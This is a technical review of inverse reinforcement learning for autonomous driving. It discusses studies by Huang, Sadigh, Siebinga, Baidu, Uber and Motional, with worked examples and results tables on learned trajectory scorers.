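| Stay close | 0 | 1.0 s | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| Ease off | 2 | 1.5 s | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
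| Drop back | 5 | 2.5 s | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.70 |

IRL infers the weights from the observed plans. Suppose the model starts with A's weights and the recordings show someone who always drops back. Under A's weights, the expected speed loss is 1.36 and the expected risk is 0.28, but the recordings average 5 and 0.08. The update therefore reduces the penalty on lost speed and increases the penalty on risk, which moves the weights towards B's.

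The weights also reflect influences on driving that the features leave out. If a driver drops back because an exit is coming up, a model with no feature for exits will learn a large penalty on short headways.

### From three plans to a continuum

A driver can follow infinitely many trajectories, so the partition function becomes an integral over all sequences of steering and acceleration commands. A grid of positions, speeds and accelerations for several vehicles would be far too large for value iteration. Researchers have used three main shortcuts.

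One is to look only at the immediate surroundings of the recorded trajectory, using a formula from Sergey Levine and Vladlen Koltun. Let u be the recorded commands and R(u) their reward. Near u, replace the reward with a quadratic that has the same slope g and the same matrix of second derivatives H. The integral then has an exact solution, and the log-probability of the recording is

log P(u) ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| + constant

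At a peak of the reward the slope is zero, so the first term vanishes. Elsewhere the term is negative, which counts against weights under which the driver could have done better with a small correction. The second term is larger for weights that make the peak sharp, so that nearby alternatives are clearly worse. This method needs no planner during training. However, it ignores alternatives far from the recorded driving, such as overtaking a lorry that the driver chose to follow. The formula also breaks down if the reward curves upwards in some direction, because the determinant of −H can then be negative, which leaves its logarithm undefined.

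In *Learning driving styles for autonomous vehicles from demonstration* (2015), Markus Kuderer, Shilpa Gulati and Wolfram Burgard proposed that a user teach the car a style by driving it. Their method represents a trajectory as a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces. It finds the best spline under the current weights and uses the features of that one trajectory in place of the average over all trajectories, much as LEARCH did for off-road driving. Huang and colleagues object that this assumes too much, since human driving is often suboptimal and a situation may have several good solutions.

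For each recorded situation, their own method samples smooth five-second trajectories that end at up to 5 metres per second above or below the current speed, in the current lane or a neighbouring one. This gives at most 33 candidates, and the partition function is again a sum, as in the table above. The candidates don't depend on the weights, so the program computes their features once and reuses them in every update, whereas the Oxford method had to plan again each time. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020) also builds on sampling and aims to infer from real traffic data what human drivers optimise. The weakness of sampling is that the inferred weights depend on which candidates the sampler includes.

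### Swerves, test routes and a Los Angeles freeway

*Human-like Planning of Swerve Maneuvers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Gu, Dolan and Lee, 2016) is the smallest of the main studies and the most revealing about whether weights describe a person. Four people drove around cones on a closed course, repeating each layout four times, and the researchers merged each person's four runs of a layout into one trajectory. They then searched for five path weights and three acceleration limits that made their planner reproduce that trajectory. This is IRL in a loose sense, because the search minimises the distance from the demonstration and involves no probabilities.

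The fit was close, with average errors of 0.12 metres in position and 0.23 metres per second in speed for a single obstacle, and 0.22 metres and 0.51 metres per second for two obstacles on opposite sides. But when Gu and colleagues applied the parameters learned from the single obstacle to two obstacles on the same side, the errors rose to 0.49 metres and 3.4 metres per second. They blamed the randomness of human driving and the shortage of data, and conceded that the parameters were overfitted.

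The learned weights show the same problem. For the first driver, the weight on staying near the centre of the lane was 0.10 with one obstacle and 0.48 with two. For the fourth driver, the limit on sideways acceleration fell from 3.9 to 0.89 metres per second squared. The drivers' styles presumably did not change with the arrangement of cones, so eight numbers fitted to one averaged trajectory can describe that trajectory well without capturing the driver's style.

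In *Driving with Style*, Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019) at Volkswagen had the more practical aim of sparing their experts the tedious job of tuning a planner by hand. The planner searches forward from the car's current state and produces about 4,000 possible plans in each cycle, which it ranks by a weighted sum of 12 features. Seven concern the car's motion, and the rest include distance to the lane centre and to kerbs. For training, Rosbach and colleagues used the plans closest to what a human driver had done as the demonstrations, which guarantees that the planner can reproduce them. They computed the partition function from the other plans, so normal planning already includes most of the computation that IRL needs.

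Rosbach and colleagues tested the result on separate stretches of road, using recordings from a prototype vehicle. Training from random weights reduced the average distance between the planner's choice and the human's path by 73% on straight stretches and 43% on curves. Training from an expert's weights reduced it by 22% and 4%. They conclude that the learned rewards exceed manual tuning, but the margin on curves is small, and the comparison is a little unfair to the expert, who had tuned one set of weights for general driving while IRL produced separate sets for straights and curves.

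The test was also easy in other ways. The researchers recorded static scenes and switched off object recognition, so the planner had no traffic to handle. After every planning cycle, they reset the car to the human's recorded position, so errors could not build up. Rosbach's doctoral thesis describes a later method in which a network predicts the reward function from the situation, so nobody has to train separate weights for each type of road.

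Huang and colleagues used real traffic data from many more drivers, recorded by cameras above a 640-metre section of US Highway 101 in Los Angeles during a morning rush hour. They picked 100 vehicles, half of which changed lanes, and inferred weights for seven features of each driver's behaviour. They fixed the weight of an eighth feature, collision, at −10 because this gave better accuracy than learning it. One feature measures courtesy by adding up the braking that the driver's plan would force on the cars behind.

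The error is the distance, after five seconds, between the driver's real position and the nearest of the model's three most probable trajectories.

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Separate weights for each driver | 2.07 m |
| One set of weights for everyone | 2.68 m |
| Hand-written rules for following and changing lanes | 4.50 m |
| Constant velocity | 4.99 m |

Both learned models were allowed three predictions and the hand-written rules only one, so the gap between them is partly an artefact of the scoring. This does not affect the comparison between separate and shared weights, but that comparison has other weaknesses. Huang and colleagues learned the shared weights from only 20 vehicles. Each vehicle was in view for only 50 to 70 seconds, which they cut into 50 five-second segments that must overlap heavily. They randomly assigned 35 segments to training and 15 to testing, so most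 test segments share several seconds with a training segment. Some of the personal weights' advantage could therefore come from the traffic in that particular minute. A claim about personal style needs observations of the same driver on another day, and nobody made them.

The experiments give firmer evidence that other drivers' reactions matter. In the main version, a simulated car behind slows down if the candidate trajectory cuts in front of it. When Huang and colleagues made the other cars follow their recorded paths instead, the shared weights fitted the training data slightly better, but the test error rose from 2.68 to 3.17 metres. If other cars never yield, reasonable lane changes appear to end in crashes, which distorts the set of alternatives that IRL compares with the human's choice. Removing the courtesy feature raised the error further, to 3.41 metres.

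### One reward for many drivers

Using the same feature weights for all drivers assumes that they want roughly the same thing. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*, argue that most traditional IRL algorithms cannot adequately capture the diversity of human behaviour, and learn a distribution over cost functions instead. Koev (2026), in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, a master's thesis from Delft, writes that a single reward learned from both calm and assertive drivers tends to settle on an average that represents neither. Koev learns the general dynamics of driving from everyone and adds a separate term for the car's effect on its neighbours, so that the designer, rather than the data, determines how considerate the car should be. Koev argues that regulators can check such an explicit setting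 more easily.

Another approach is to learn several rewards. *EscIRL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) needs only a few demonstrations from a mixture of scenarios. It contrasts the scenarios to learn a range of specialised rewards, then repeatedly refines the sets it contrasts. On two datasets of recorded traffic, it predicted trajectories 41.3% better on average than earlier neural-network and IRL methods. *Human-like decision making for automated vehicles using driving style-guided inverse reinforcement learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups drivers by risk perception and driving preference, and learns a reward for each group. Grouping is a sensible compromise because a single driver usually supplies little data.

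None of these recent methods drove a car on a road in its reported tests. Koev used simulators, and EscIRL was tested on recordings. Liu and colleagues came closest with a hardware-in-the-loop test, which connects real computing hardware to a simulated vehicle. Their method's decisions came within about a metre of human ones, but each took 0.99 seconds to compute, which is slow for a planner that should update its plan several times a second.

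A driving style can be learned without a short list of features. In *Advanced planning for autonomous vehicles using reinforcement learning and deep inverse reinforcement learning* (2019), You, Lu and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Ford used a deep network to represent an expert's reward. They did not need to sample trajectories because they simplified the traffic drastically. In their simulated motorway, the car has five actions, and the 960 states record only whether the cells around the car are occupied and which way the road bends. The state omits vehicle speeds, so the model cannot directly represent a preference for a two-second headway, for instance.

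### Predicting how another driver will respond

A reward inferred from human driving can also help a robot car anticipate the people around it. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner on this idea. Most planners predict where other cars will go and then keep out of the way, which makes them timid. Sadigh and colleagues assume instead that the human will respond to whatever the robot does by maximising a reward of their own. With x for the current state, u_R for the robot's actions and u_H for the human's, the robot solves one optimisation problem inside another:

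u_H*(u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(u_R))

IRL supplies the human's reward R_H, and engineers write the robot's reward R_R. When the robot wants to merge, a planner that treats the human as a moving obstacle waits and slots in behind. The nested planner predicts that the human will brake to avoid a crash, so Sadigh and colleagues' robot merges in front. In other examples, it blocks two lanes to make the human move into a third, or backs up slightly at an intersection to encourage the human to go first. Nobody programmed these behaviours, which emerged from the optimisation. A user study suggested that the robot could change what people did, although the participants drove in a top-down computer simulation.

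The scheme depends on R_H being right, because the merge is dangerous if the human does not brake. In *Analyzing the Suitability of Cost Functions for Explaining and Imitating Human Driving Behavior* (2020), Maximilian Naumann, Liting Sun and colleagues asked to what extent a cost function can account for human driving. They reviewed the cost functions then in use and learned weights from human trajectories in three kinds of scenario.

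Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, tested the driver model of Sadigh and colleagues much more rigorously. They rebuilt it with the same four features (preferred speed, lane keeping, staying on the road and avoiding collisions) and fitted separate weights to each of 5,581 lane changes that drones filmed on German motorways. They used only lane changes to the left, because German drivers return to the right to obey a traffic rule that the reward does not include.

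The fitting failed for 2,302 of the lane changes, or 41%. Siebinga and colleagues traced this to the speed feature. They did not know each driver's preferred speed, so they used the highest speed in the recording. A driver who waits behind a lorry before pulling out spends much of the clip below that speed, and the fitting procedure seems to have produced weights that favour low speed. A reward that rises with distance from the preferred speed curves upwards, and the local approximation fails for rewards with that shape.

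They then tested each of the 3,279 successfully fitted models in the situation it had learned from, giving it the exact future paths of the other cars. Only 40% changed lanes as the human had, while 27% hit another vehicle, 18% stayed in their lane and 15% left the road. Counting the failed fits, the model reproduced the human's decision in fewer than a quarter of the original lane changes. Even the models that changed lanes successfully did so with a much shorter time to collision than the human drivers.

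These results count strongly against this model, but they are not a clean test of reward inference because the planner looked only five video frames ahead. That is a fifth of a second, in which a car at the average speed of 29.7 metres per second travels about six metres. A planner with such a short horizon could easily collide even with sensible weights. Huang and colleagues, whose candidate trajectories lasted five seconds and whose features included headway and courtesy, did far better on a different motorway. The choice of features and horizon may therefore matter more than the choice of IRL algorithm. Siebinga and colleagues do show that a convincing demonstration in a simple simulator is poor evidence that an inferred reward will predict how people behave in traffic.

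### Whether passengers want their own style

Kuderer and colleagues assumed that a car should drive as its owner does. Basu, Yang and colleagues tested this assumption in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018). Fifteen students drove a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals through 14 tasks, such as merging and turning at lights. In a later session they rode as passengers in a simulated autonomous car and rated an aggressive style, a defensive style, another participant's style and their own. To stop participants from recognising their own driving, the researchers changed the scenery and the order of the tasks, and smoothed out the jitter caused by the simulator's oversensitive steering. They scored how defensive each style was from features such as headway and speed through turns.

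On average, the participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. Nine of the 15 chose a style other than their own on at least one task. Yet most of them believed they were choosing their own. The style people preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they thought was theirs, which had a correlation of only 0.40 with their actual driving. Depending on the task, 46% to 67% failed to identify their own driving.

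The study was small, its simulator did not move, and participants could pick only from the styles on offer. The preference for caution was significant on only two of the four test tasks, and on one of the others several people had driven more defensively than the defensive car. One of them complained that the car left more room than they would have, although it was replaying their own driving. The style people want seems to depend on the situation as well as the person, so the remedy can't be as simple as adding a fixed amount of caution to someone's weights.

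Even if people do roughly maximise a reward when they drive, IRL recovers the reward they have as drivers, who control the car and know what it is about to do. Passengers have neither that control nor that knowledge, so the driver's reward is the wrong one for them. More recordings would make the estimate of the driver's reward more accurate, but would not solve this problem.

Gu and colleagues tried to avoid this by asking their four drivers to drive in whatever way would feel comfortable if the car were driving itself. To follow that instruction, people must know what they would like as passengers and be able to drive that way. Basu and colleagues doubt that they can, and suggest that cars will need other kinds of guidance from their users. *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, Basu's doctoral dissertation, pursued the same goal of learning an objective that follows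 the passenger's preferences. One option is to ask people to compare rides they have just experienced, since the participants in the simulator had no trouble saying which they preferred. Huang and colleagues' improvement from 2.68 to 2.07 metres measures how closely a set of weights reproduces someone's driving, but the same person might well have preferred to ride in a car using the shared weights.

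## Learning to rank sampled trajectories

Huang and colleagues scored at most 33 candidate trajectories per scene, and Rosbach and colleagues reused the plans their planner had already produced. Companies with far more driving data also compare the human's trajectory with a finite set of sampled ones, so they never have to solve a planning problem during training. In the Oxford cost-map method, planning took about 0.43 seconds per training example. At that rate, one pass through the 718 million frames Baidu used in 2018 would take a single machine nearly ten years.

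Sampling candidate trajectories also turns IRL into classification. Training makes the human's trajectory as probable as possible among the candidates, just as an image classifier is trained to make the correct label as probable as possible. *Lift, Splat, Shoot* (2020), which learns a cost map from camera images, frames planning as classification over a fixed set of template trajectories.

The probabilities now depend on which trajectories are sampled. In the earlier example of a car behind a slow lorry, overtaking, following and braking had rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and overtaking had a probability of 0.67. Suppose the sampler also proposes overtaking half a second later, with the same features and so the same reward. The partition function rises from 11.11 to 18.50, and the probability of the original overtaking trajectory falls to 0.40, although the road and the driver have not changed. The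 two overtaking trajectories together have a probability of 0.80, so the expected number of lane changes rises from 1.33 to 1.60, and the next training update penalises lane changes more heavily.

One remedy is to divide each exponentiated reward by the probability that the sampler would propose that trajectory, so that near-duplicates don't count twice. This can't help with trajectories the sampler never proposes. Another remedy is to replace the probabilities with a margin, as maximum margin planning did. Duplicates don't change the loss if it counts only the worst violation.

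The choice between the maximum entropy and margin losses seems to matter less than whether the cost is learned at all. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) compared the two losses using the same prediction model. Maximum entropy did only marginally better, while weights learned from data produced much more human-like plans than weights an expert set by hand. *Learning from Naturalistic Driving Data for Human-like Autonomous Highway Driving* (2020) uses a simpler method, adjusting the cost parameters so that the lowest-cost candidate comes close to what drivers on Beijing motorways did.

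### Baidu's comparisons within a scene

In *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan, Xia and colleagues (2018) wanted to stop hand-tuning the planner in Apollo, an open-source driving platform from the Chinese technology company Baidu. Engineers needed thousands of driving scenarios to judge one set of parameters, and parameters that worked in simple scenes often needed more tuning in complicated ones.

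Rank-based conditional IRL compares trajectories only within the same scene. Suppose a human driver keeps a gap of 50 metres on a motorway, where randomly sampled trajectories average 30, and a gap of 8 metres in a traffic jam, where they average 4. In both scenes the human leaves more room than the average sample. But if a program pools the scenes, a random motorway trajectory with a 30-metre gap looks much more human than the human's own trajectory in the jam. Comparing trajectories within each scene removes the effect of the difference in typical gaps between scenes.

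The method draws random trajectories instead of searching for the best one under the current reward. It assumes that the human's trajectory would, on average, rank near the top among them.

1. Take a recorded scene and sample random trajectories for it, using the same sampler that the car uses when it drives.
2. Describe each trajectory by 21 features at each of 18 moments over eight seconds. They include the offset from the lane centre, acceleration, jerk, the speed limit and the distance to the closest obstacle.
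3. Pass the human's trajectory and a sampled one through two copies of the same small network. It has 15 hidden nodes and gives a reward for each moment. A weighted sum over the moments gives the trajectory's score, and the network learns those weights as well.
4. Compare the scores. If the sampled trajectory is ahead, the loss equals the difference. If the human's is ahead, the loss becomes negative, at only a twentieth of the difference, so training concentrates on pairs in the wrong order.

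Two copies of a network that share weights form a Siamese network. Training happens offline, so no car drives in traffic with a partly trained reward function.

Fan and colleagues started from more than 1,000 hours of expert driving and removed frames without obstacles or changes of speed. That left 718 million frames, for which they generated 2.8 billion sampled trajectories, about four per frame. There were far fewer independent examples than frames. If the recordings were close to 1,000 hours long, there were about 200 frames for every second of driving, and neighbouring frames must be almost identical. The network had only a few hundred weights, and about two passes through the data were enough to train it.

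They tested the learned reward in more than 3,400 simulated cases of about two minutes each, which included stopping, turning, yielding and overtaking. For comparison, they trained the same kind of scorer to classify trajectories as human or random without regard to the scene.

| Share within limits | Comparison within scenes | Pooled classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | 100% | 100% |
| Speed limit | 100% | 99.49% |
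| Longitudinal acceleration | 99.33% | 86.80% |
| Longitudinal jerk | 97.77% | 71.20% |
| Lateral acceleration | 99.97% | 99.97% |
| Lateral jerk | 82.77% | 82.57% |

The lateral results are nearly the same because the method tuned only the car's speed along a given path, within the planner that Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2018) described in *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner*. The longitudinal results differ a lot. Fan and colleagues call the classifier a generative adversarial network (GAN), but they describe no generator that learns to fool it. The experiment therefore mainly tests comparing trajectories within scenes, and the evidence on that point is good.

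Fan and colleagues designed their method to replace hand-tuning, but they give no results for a hand-tuned cost, so they don't show that the learned reward beats an engineer's. They report more than 25,000 miles of road driving with the tuned reward between April and July 2018. They call the performance good, but they don't say how often safety drivers took over or how the cars drove before the tuning.

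There is little evidence of later use in Apollo. Baidu's patent *Auto-tuning motion planning system for autonomous vehicles* covers sampling trajectories, ranking them with the learned reward and driving the highest-ranked one, but a patent does not show that Baidu's cars used the method. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning-Based Tune-Free Control Framework for Large Scale Autonomous Driving System Deployment*, automated the tuning of Apollo's controller, the software that carries out the plan. They used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses new settings to try based on earlier results, instead of IRL. *Exploring Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving with Feedback Synthesizer and Differentiable Rasterization* (2021) took its input from Apollo's perception system and trained a planner by imitation plus extra losses for the driving task, also without inferring a reward.

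### Uber's cost volume

Baidu's network scored features that engineers had chosen, whereas Uber's Neural Motion Planner, first presented in 2019, learned its costs directly from lidar and a detailed map. *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (Zeng, Luo et al., 2021) describes a version in which a convolutional network reads ten lidar sweeps together with map layers for features such as lanes and traffic lights. One branch detects other vehicles and forecasts their motion. The other produces a cost volume, a stack of seven cost maps that cover the next three seconds at half-second intervals. Each map covers about 141 by 80 metres in 20-centimetre cells, so the volume contains nearly two million costs. Because each moment has its own map, the planner can account for moving traffic, which the single Oxford map could not handle.

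To plan, the system samples trajectories that a car can physically follow. These are straight lines, arcs and clothoids (the curve a car traces when the driver turns the wheel at a steady rate), each combined with a constant acceleration. For each trajectory, the system adds up the costs of the cells it occupies at each moment, then chooses the trajectory with the lowest total cost.

Nobody can label the correct cost of a cell, so training uses a margin between the human's trajectory and sampled ones. At each moment the loss is

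max(0, c_human − c_sample + d + γ)

Here c_human and c_sample are the costs of the two cells, d is the distance between them in metres, and γ is a fixed penalty that applies if the sampled trajectory breaks a traffic rule at that moment, such as by hitting another car or running a red light. The program adds up each sample's losses over time and updates the network using only the sample with the largest total. Suppose the human's cell has a cost of 3 and a sampled cell four metres away has a cost of 5. The loss is 3 − 5 + 4 = 2, and training widens the gap between the costs until it reaches 4. If the sampled trajectory also hits a car there, and γ is 10, the gap has to reach 14.

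Zeng and colleagues trained on 5,000 recorded scenarios from several North American cities and tested on 1,000. They counted a collision when the plan overlapped with another vehicle in the recording.

| Planner | Distance from human after 3 s | Collisions within 3 s | Solid yellow line crossed within 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation of own past motion | 2.03 m | 1.81% | 6.73% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.92 m | 1.72% | 5.38% |
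| Adaptive cruise control | 2.80 m | 2.39% | 0.64% |
| Hand-written cost | 2.99 m | 2.21% | 5.02% |
| Neural Motion Planner | 2.35 m | 0.78% | 2.99% |

Distance from the human trajectory is a poor guide to safety here, since behaviour cloning stayed closest to the human but collided more than twice as often as the Neural Motion Planner. It did hardly better than the extrapolation, which uses no information from outside the car, so the cloned network had probably learned little more than to continue the car's own motion.

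The comparison with the hand-written cost is fair in that both used the same sampler and only the costs differed, but the hand-written cost is a weak baseline. It had just three values: 0 for road the car could take, 255 for detected objects and 100 for everything else. Engineers who spend years tuning a planner end up with a much better cost. All the results are also open-loop.

In an ablation, Zeng and colleagues retrained the network with parts of the method removed. Without the rule penalty γ, collisions rose from 0.78% to 1.40%, about two-thirds of the way back to behaviour cloning. Removing the training on detected vehicles as well left the figure almost unchanged, at 1.42%. Most of the advantage over behaviour cloning therefore came from the penalty, which an engineer had set to mark collisions and red-light violations as especially bad. This makes sense because the human's trajectory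 shows the network which option was best, but not how much worse a crash is than a harmless deviation of the same size.

Later planners learned less of the cost. *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (Sadat, Casas and colleagues, 2020), from the same group, built it from predictions of which kinds of road user will occupy each place. This was meant to keep the cost consistent with what the model perceives. In the Neural Motion Planner, costs and detections come from separate branches, so a place where a car is detected may not get a high cost. *Jointly Learnable Behavior and Trajectory Planning for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) had already gone back to a weighted sum of cost terms, trained with a margin loss and an imitation loss that is backpropagated through the trajectory optimiser. *QuAD* (2024) first trains a model to perceive and forecast, then freezes it and learns only the weights that combine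 the costs, which is close to the older work on driving styles but with much better perception. Its training loss uses a larger margin for sampled trajectories that collide and for those far from the expert's.

### Critics that tune a rule-based planner

*Fast Parameter Tuning for Rule-base Planners towards Human-like Driving* (2022) uses a learned scorer to choose the parameters of a conventional planner, which then drives without the scorer. Engineers can still understand the planner's rules, and its physical and safety constraints still apply. The reported tuning time is 95.25% shorter than with manual tuning, partly because many trials run in parallel.

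A patent application, *Learning-Based Critic for Tuning a Motion Planner of Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2023), describes a critic that assigns costs to trajectories. For each human trajectory, a sampler produces perhaps 1,000 variants with the same start and end but different accelerations. Training teaches the critic to assign the human trajectory a cost near zero and each variant a cost near its distance from the human trajectory, measured on features such as speed, acceleration and jerk. Bayesian optimisation then searches for planner parameters that give a low total cost over many scenarios. The inventors prefer this target to maximum entropy IRL because the cost decreases smoothly as trajectories approach human driving, with no local optima.

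The drawback of this convenience is that a safe deviation from the human's driving can be penalised as much as a dangerous one. For example, when a driver brakes for a queue, one variant might have the car 2 metres per second slower than the driver throughout the approach, and another 2 metres per second faster. Both are the same distance from the human's speed, so the critic learns to penalise both equally, even though only the faster car might hit the back of the queue. The application describes this method as IRL, but the critic comes close to behaviour cloning, because it infers what a human would have done and measures how far the planner's output is from that.

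The application also describes cases where the critic assigns a high cost to good planner behavior or a low cost to bad behavior, usually because the situation was rare in the training data. Engineers add these cases to the data and retrain. A companion application, *Hybrid Performance Critic for Planning Module's Parameter Tuning in Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (2023), relies less on the learned score. It first checks the plan against safety rules, such as whether any section of the car comes too close to an object. A plan that breaks a rule gets a worse score than any the learned model can produce, and the model scores only the plans that pass.

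These critics are probably the clearest sign that Baidu's 2018 idea was taken up again. A related 2022 preprint by Shu Jiang and colleagues uses the same acceleration sampler, and five of its authors had worked on the controller tuning at Baidu. By then the aim was to adjust the rule-based planner from outside, and the planner still used its own cost function on the road.

### Scoring rules written as logic

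*FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) learns a scorer that people can read. Engineers supply 83 predicates, 63 describing the situation and 20 describing the plan. Each returns a number between −1 and 1, which is positive if the predicate is true. The scorer combines these numbers with logical operators. "And" takes the smaller value, "or" takes the larger, "not" flips the sign, "always" takes the minimum over time and "eventually" takes the maximum. Smoothed versions of these operators have useful gradients, so ordinary training can be used to select the operators and tune the thresholds inside the predicates.

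One learned rule allows a car to exceed the speed limit only if it is overtaking. In logical terms, the plan must stay within the limit or eventually overtake, and its score is the larger of its scores for these two conditions. A speeding plan that scores −0.4 for the limit and −0.6 for overtaking gets −0.4 and fails. If it does overtake and scores 0.5 for that, it gets 0.5 and passes.

FLoRA learns from good driving alone, without sampled trajectories as bad examples, so the easiest way for it to give every demonstration a perfect score would be to learn a rule that is always true, such as "the gap is safe or it isn't". Xiong and colleagues prevent this by tightening the thresholds slightly at each update and by favouring "and" over "or". When they removed either measure in a car-following test, the program learned only trivial rules.

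The scorer was tested in closed loop on nuPlan, a benchmark that combines recorded city driving with a simulator. Other cars either followed their recorded paths or reacted according to a simple driver model. nuPlan's scores run from 0 to 1 and cover safety, traffic rules, progress and comfort.

| Scorer | Recorded traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-written rules | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Neural critic (Jiang and colleagues) | 0.79 | 0.81 |
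| Learned rules | 0.92 | 0.93 |

The learned rules outperformed the expert rules by only 0.02 when the candidates came from the planner for which the experts had written their rules. With candidates from the acceleration sampler, the margin in recorded traffic grew to 0.06, so the learned rules seem to depend less on where the candidates come from. In the same test, the neural critic did worse than the expert rules, even though it was designed around that sampler.

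The number of candidate trajectories mattered about as much as the scorer. Going from 3 candidates to 15 raised the score in recorded traffic from 0.81 to 0.92, and more than 15 brought little further gain. In both training and testing, the scorer received the other cars' recorded motion for the next four seconds, whereas a car on the road has to rely on predictions. FLoRA also learns only relations between predicates that people have already thought of, so it still depends on hand-chosen features, as earlier methods did.

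### How much of a reward is left

Most of these methods learn less than a reward in the original sense. Baidu's loss depends only on differences between trajectory scores, so adding the same number to every score in a scene doesn't change it. The loss doesn't set the scale of the scores either, since doubling every score doubles the loss but leaves the ranking unchanged. The classification version determines the size of the differences, but it also leaves the overall level of the scores undetermined.

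A planner that only needs the best candidate can ignore all this, but it becomes a problem if someone wants to use the score for anything else. A car might need to recognise that every candidate is bad and call for help, but a ranking always puts some candidate first. FLoRA is a partial exception, since a score below zero means that the plan breaks the learned rules. Using the score for reinforcement learning would be harder still, because the learner adds up rewards across different situations and searches for behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that no sampler proposed during training.

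These scorers can still judge trajectories that no human drove. Engineers can remove unsafe candidates first and use the scorer to rank the rest, as Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) did on public roads in Las Vegas in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Zeng and colleagues' planner learns from demonstrations which places to avoid, with a margin loss much like the one in maximum margin planning from 2006. They don't call it IRL, and they wrote that it was unclear whether IRL could scale to realistic settings.

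The earlier example of a car with weaker brakes shows how the methods differ. The sampler will generate only trajectories that those brakes allow. A scorer that has learned to penalise closeness to the car ahead should still rank the trajectory that starts braking early highest. A critic that measures distance from a human's speed will rank highest the one that starts braking where the human did, which is too late with weaker brakes.

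## Learned scoring on public roads at Motional and Aurora

Motional, which tests self-driving cars in Las Vegas, and Aurora, which runs driverless trucks across the southern United States, have both put learned scorers into vehicles on public roads, contrary to the common account that industry dropped reward inference after the early research. Both companies combine the inferred reward with hand-written safety rules, so it is hard to tell how much the reward contributes to the driving. Motional has published experiments that partly answer this question, and Aurora has published a description of its design and a count of miles.

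### Generating and filtering candidates

DriveIRL, the planner that Phan-Minh and colleagues built at Motional, uses learning only to rank candidate trajectories. They reasoned that engineers can easily write down what makes a trajectory drivable or obviously dangerous, but not the finer points of speed and clearance.

The generator applies a range of constant accelerations along the route ahead, from a hard brake of −5 metres per second squared to a moderate 1.5. Because the car is never exactly on the centre line of its lane, the generator joins the car's current position to the route with a smooth curve. A typical scene yields 50 to 150 candidates. They all lead back to the same route, so ranking them mostly means choosing a speed.

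A safety filter then removes any candidate that could leave the car unable to stop. It assumes that every other vehicle immediately starts braking at 3.5 metres per second squared, while the car follows the candidate for one second and then brakes, building up gradually to 2.5 metres per second squared. The filter rejects the candidate if the distance to the vehicle ahead would ever fall below 1.5 metres.

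Suppose the car and the vehicle ahead are both travelling at 15 metres per second, 25 metres apart, and the vehicle ahead brakes to a stop in 32 metres. If the car holds its speed for a second before braking, it needs about 65 metres to stop and would hit the other vehicle, so the filter removes that candidate. A candidate that brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared from the start needs 45 metres and stops 12 metres short of the other vehicle, so it passes. At this speed, the car can hold steady only if it is at least 35 metres, or 2.3 seconds, behind. Many drivers leave less than that in dense traffic, so the filter is likely to make the car follow at a greater distance than they do.

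### A small scorer with six inputs

The scorer has about 88,700 parameters. It describes each candidate by six features that engineers chose:

- the time to collision with other road users, at several points along the trajectory
- the distance to the vehicle ahead, and both vehicles' speeds
- the largest jerk
- the largest sideways acceleration
- how well the trajectory respects the speed limit
- the planned positions joined to those of the past second, so that the network can detect a sudden break with the car's recent motion

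A small network processes each feature, and an attention layer then adjusts each feature based on the others. The output is a number between −1 and 1 for each feature, and the reward is a weighted sum of these six numbers. Two of the features need a forecast of other vehicles' motion. For most cars this comes from the intelligent driver model (IDM), a hand-written formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its gap to the vehicle ahead.

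Training maximises the probability of the human's choice among the candidates, as in maximum entropy IRL. The human's recorded trajectory is not one of the candidates, so Phan-Minh and colleagues substituted the closest safe candidate. They also multiplied each example's loss by (1 − P)², where P is the probability that the model gives to the right candidate. An example with P = 0.9 counts for 1% of its ordinary loss and one with P = 0.2 counts for 64%, so training concentrates on the scenes that the model gets wrong.

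The dataset contained 182,032 recordings of expert driving in Las Vegas, each 11 seconds long, for a total of 556 hours. Three-fifths of it went into training. Phan-Minh and colleagues left out recordings in which the driver changed lanes, because they mainly wanted the car to learn to follow other vehicles well.

They then removed parts of the method one at a time and ran each version in closed loop on 1,000 recorded scenes, with the other vehicles replaying their recorded motion.

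| Version | Collision rate | Tailgating rate | Comfort (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.840 |
| No time to collision | 0.055 | 0.070 | 0.790 |
| No information on the vehicle ahead | 0.004 | 0.035 | 0.817 |
| No link to past motion | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.697 |
| Human's own trajectory as the target | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.553 |
| Unsafe candidates allowed as the target | 0.036 | 0.049 | 0.823 |

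With only 1,000 scenes, the difference between 0.001 and 0.005 amounts to a handful of collisions, but the increase to 0.055 without time to collision is too large to dismiss in that way. The network learned from human driving how heavily to penalize a trajectory for a short time to collision, but engineers had to choose that measure and define how to calculate it.

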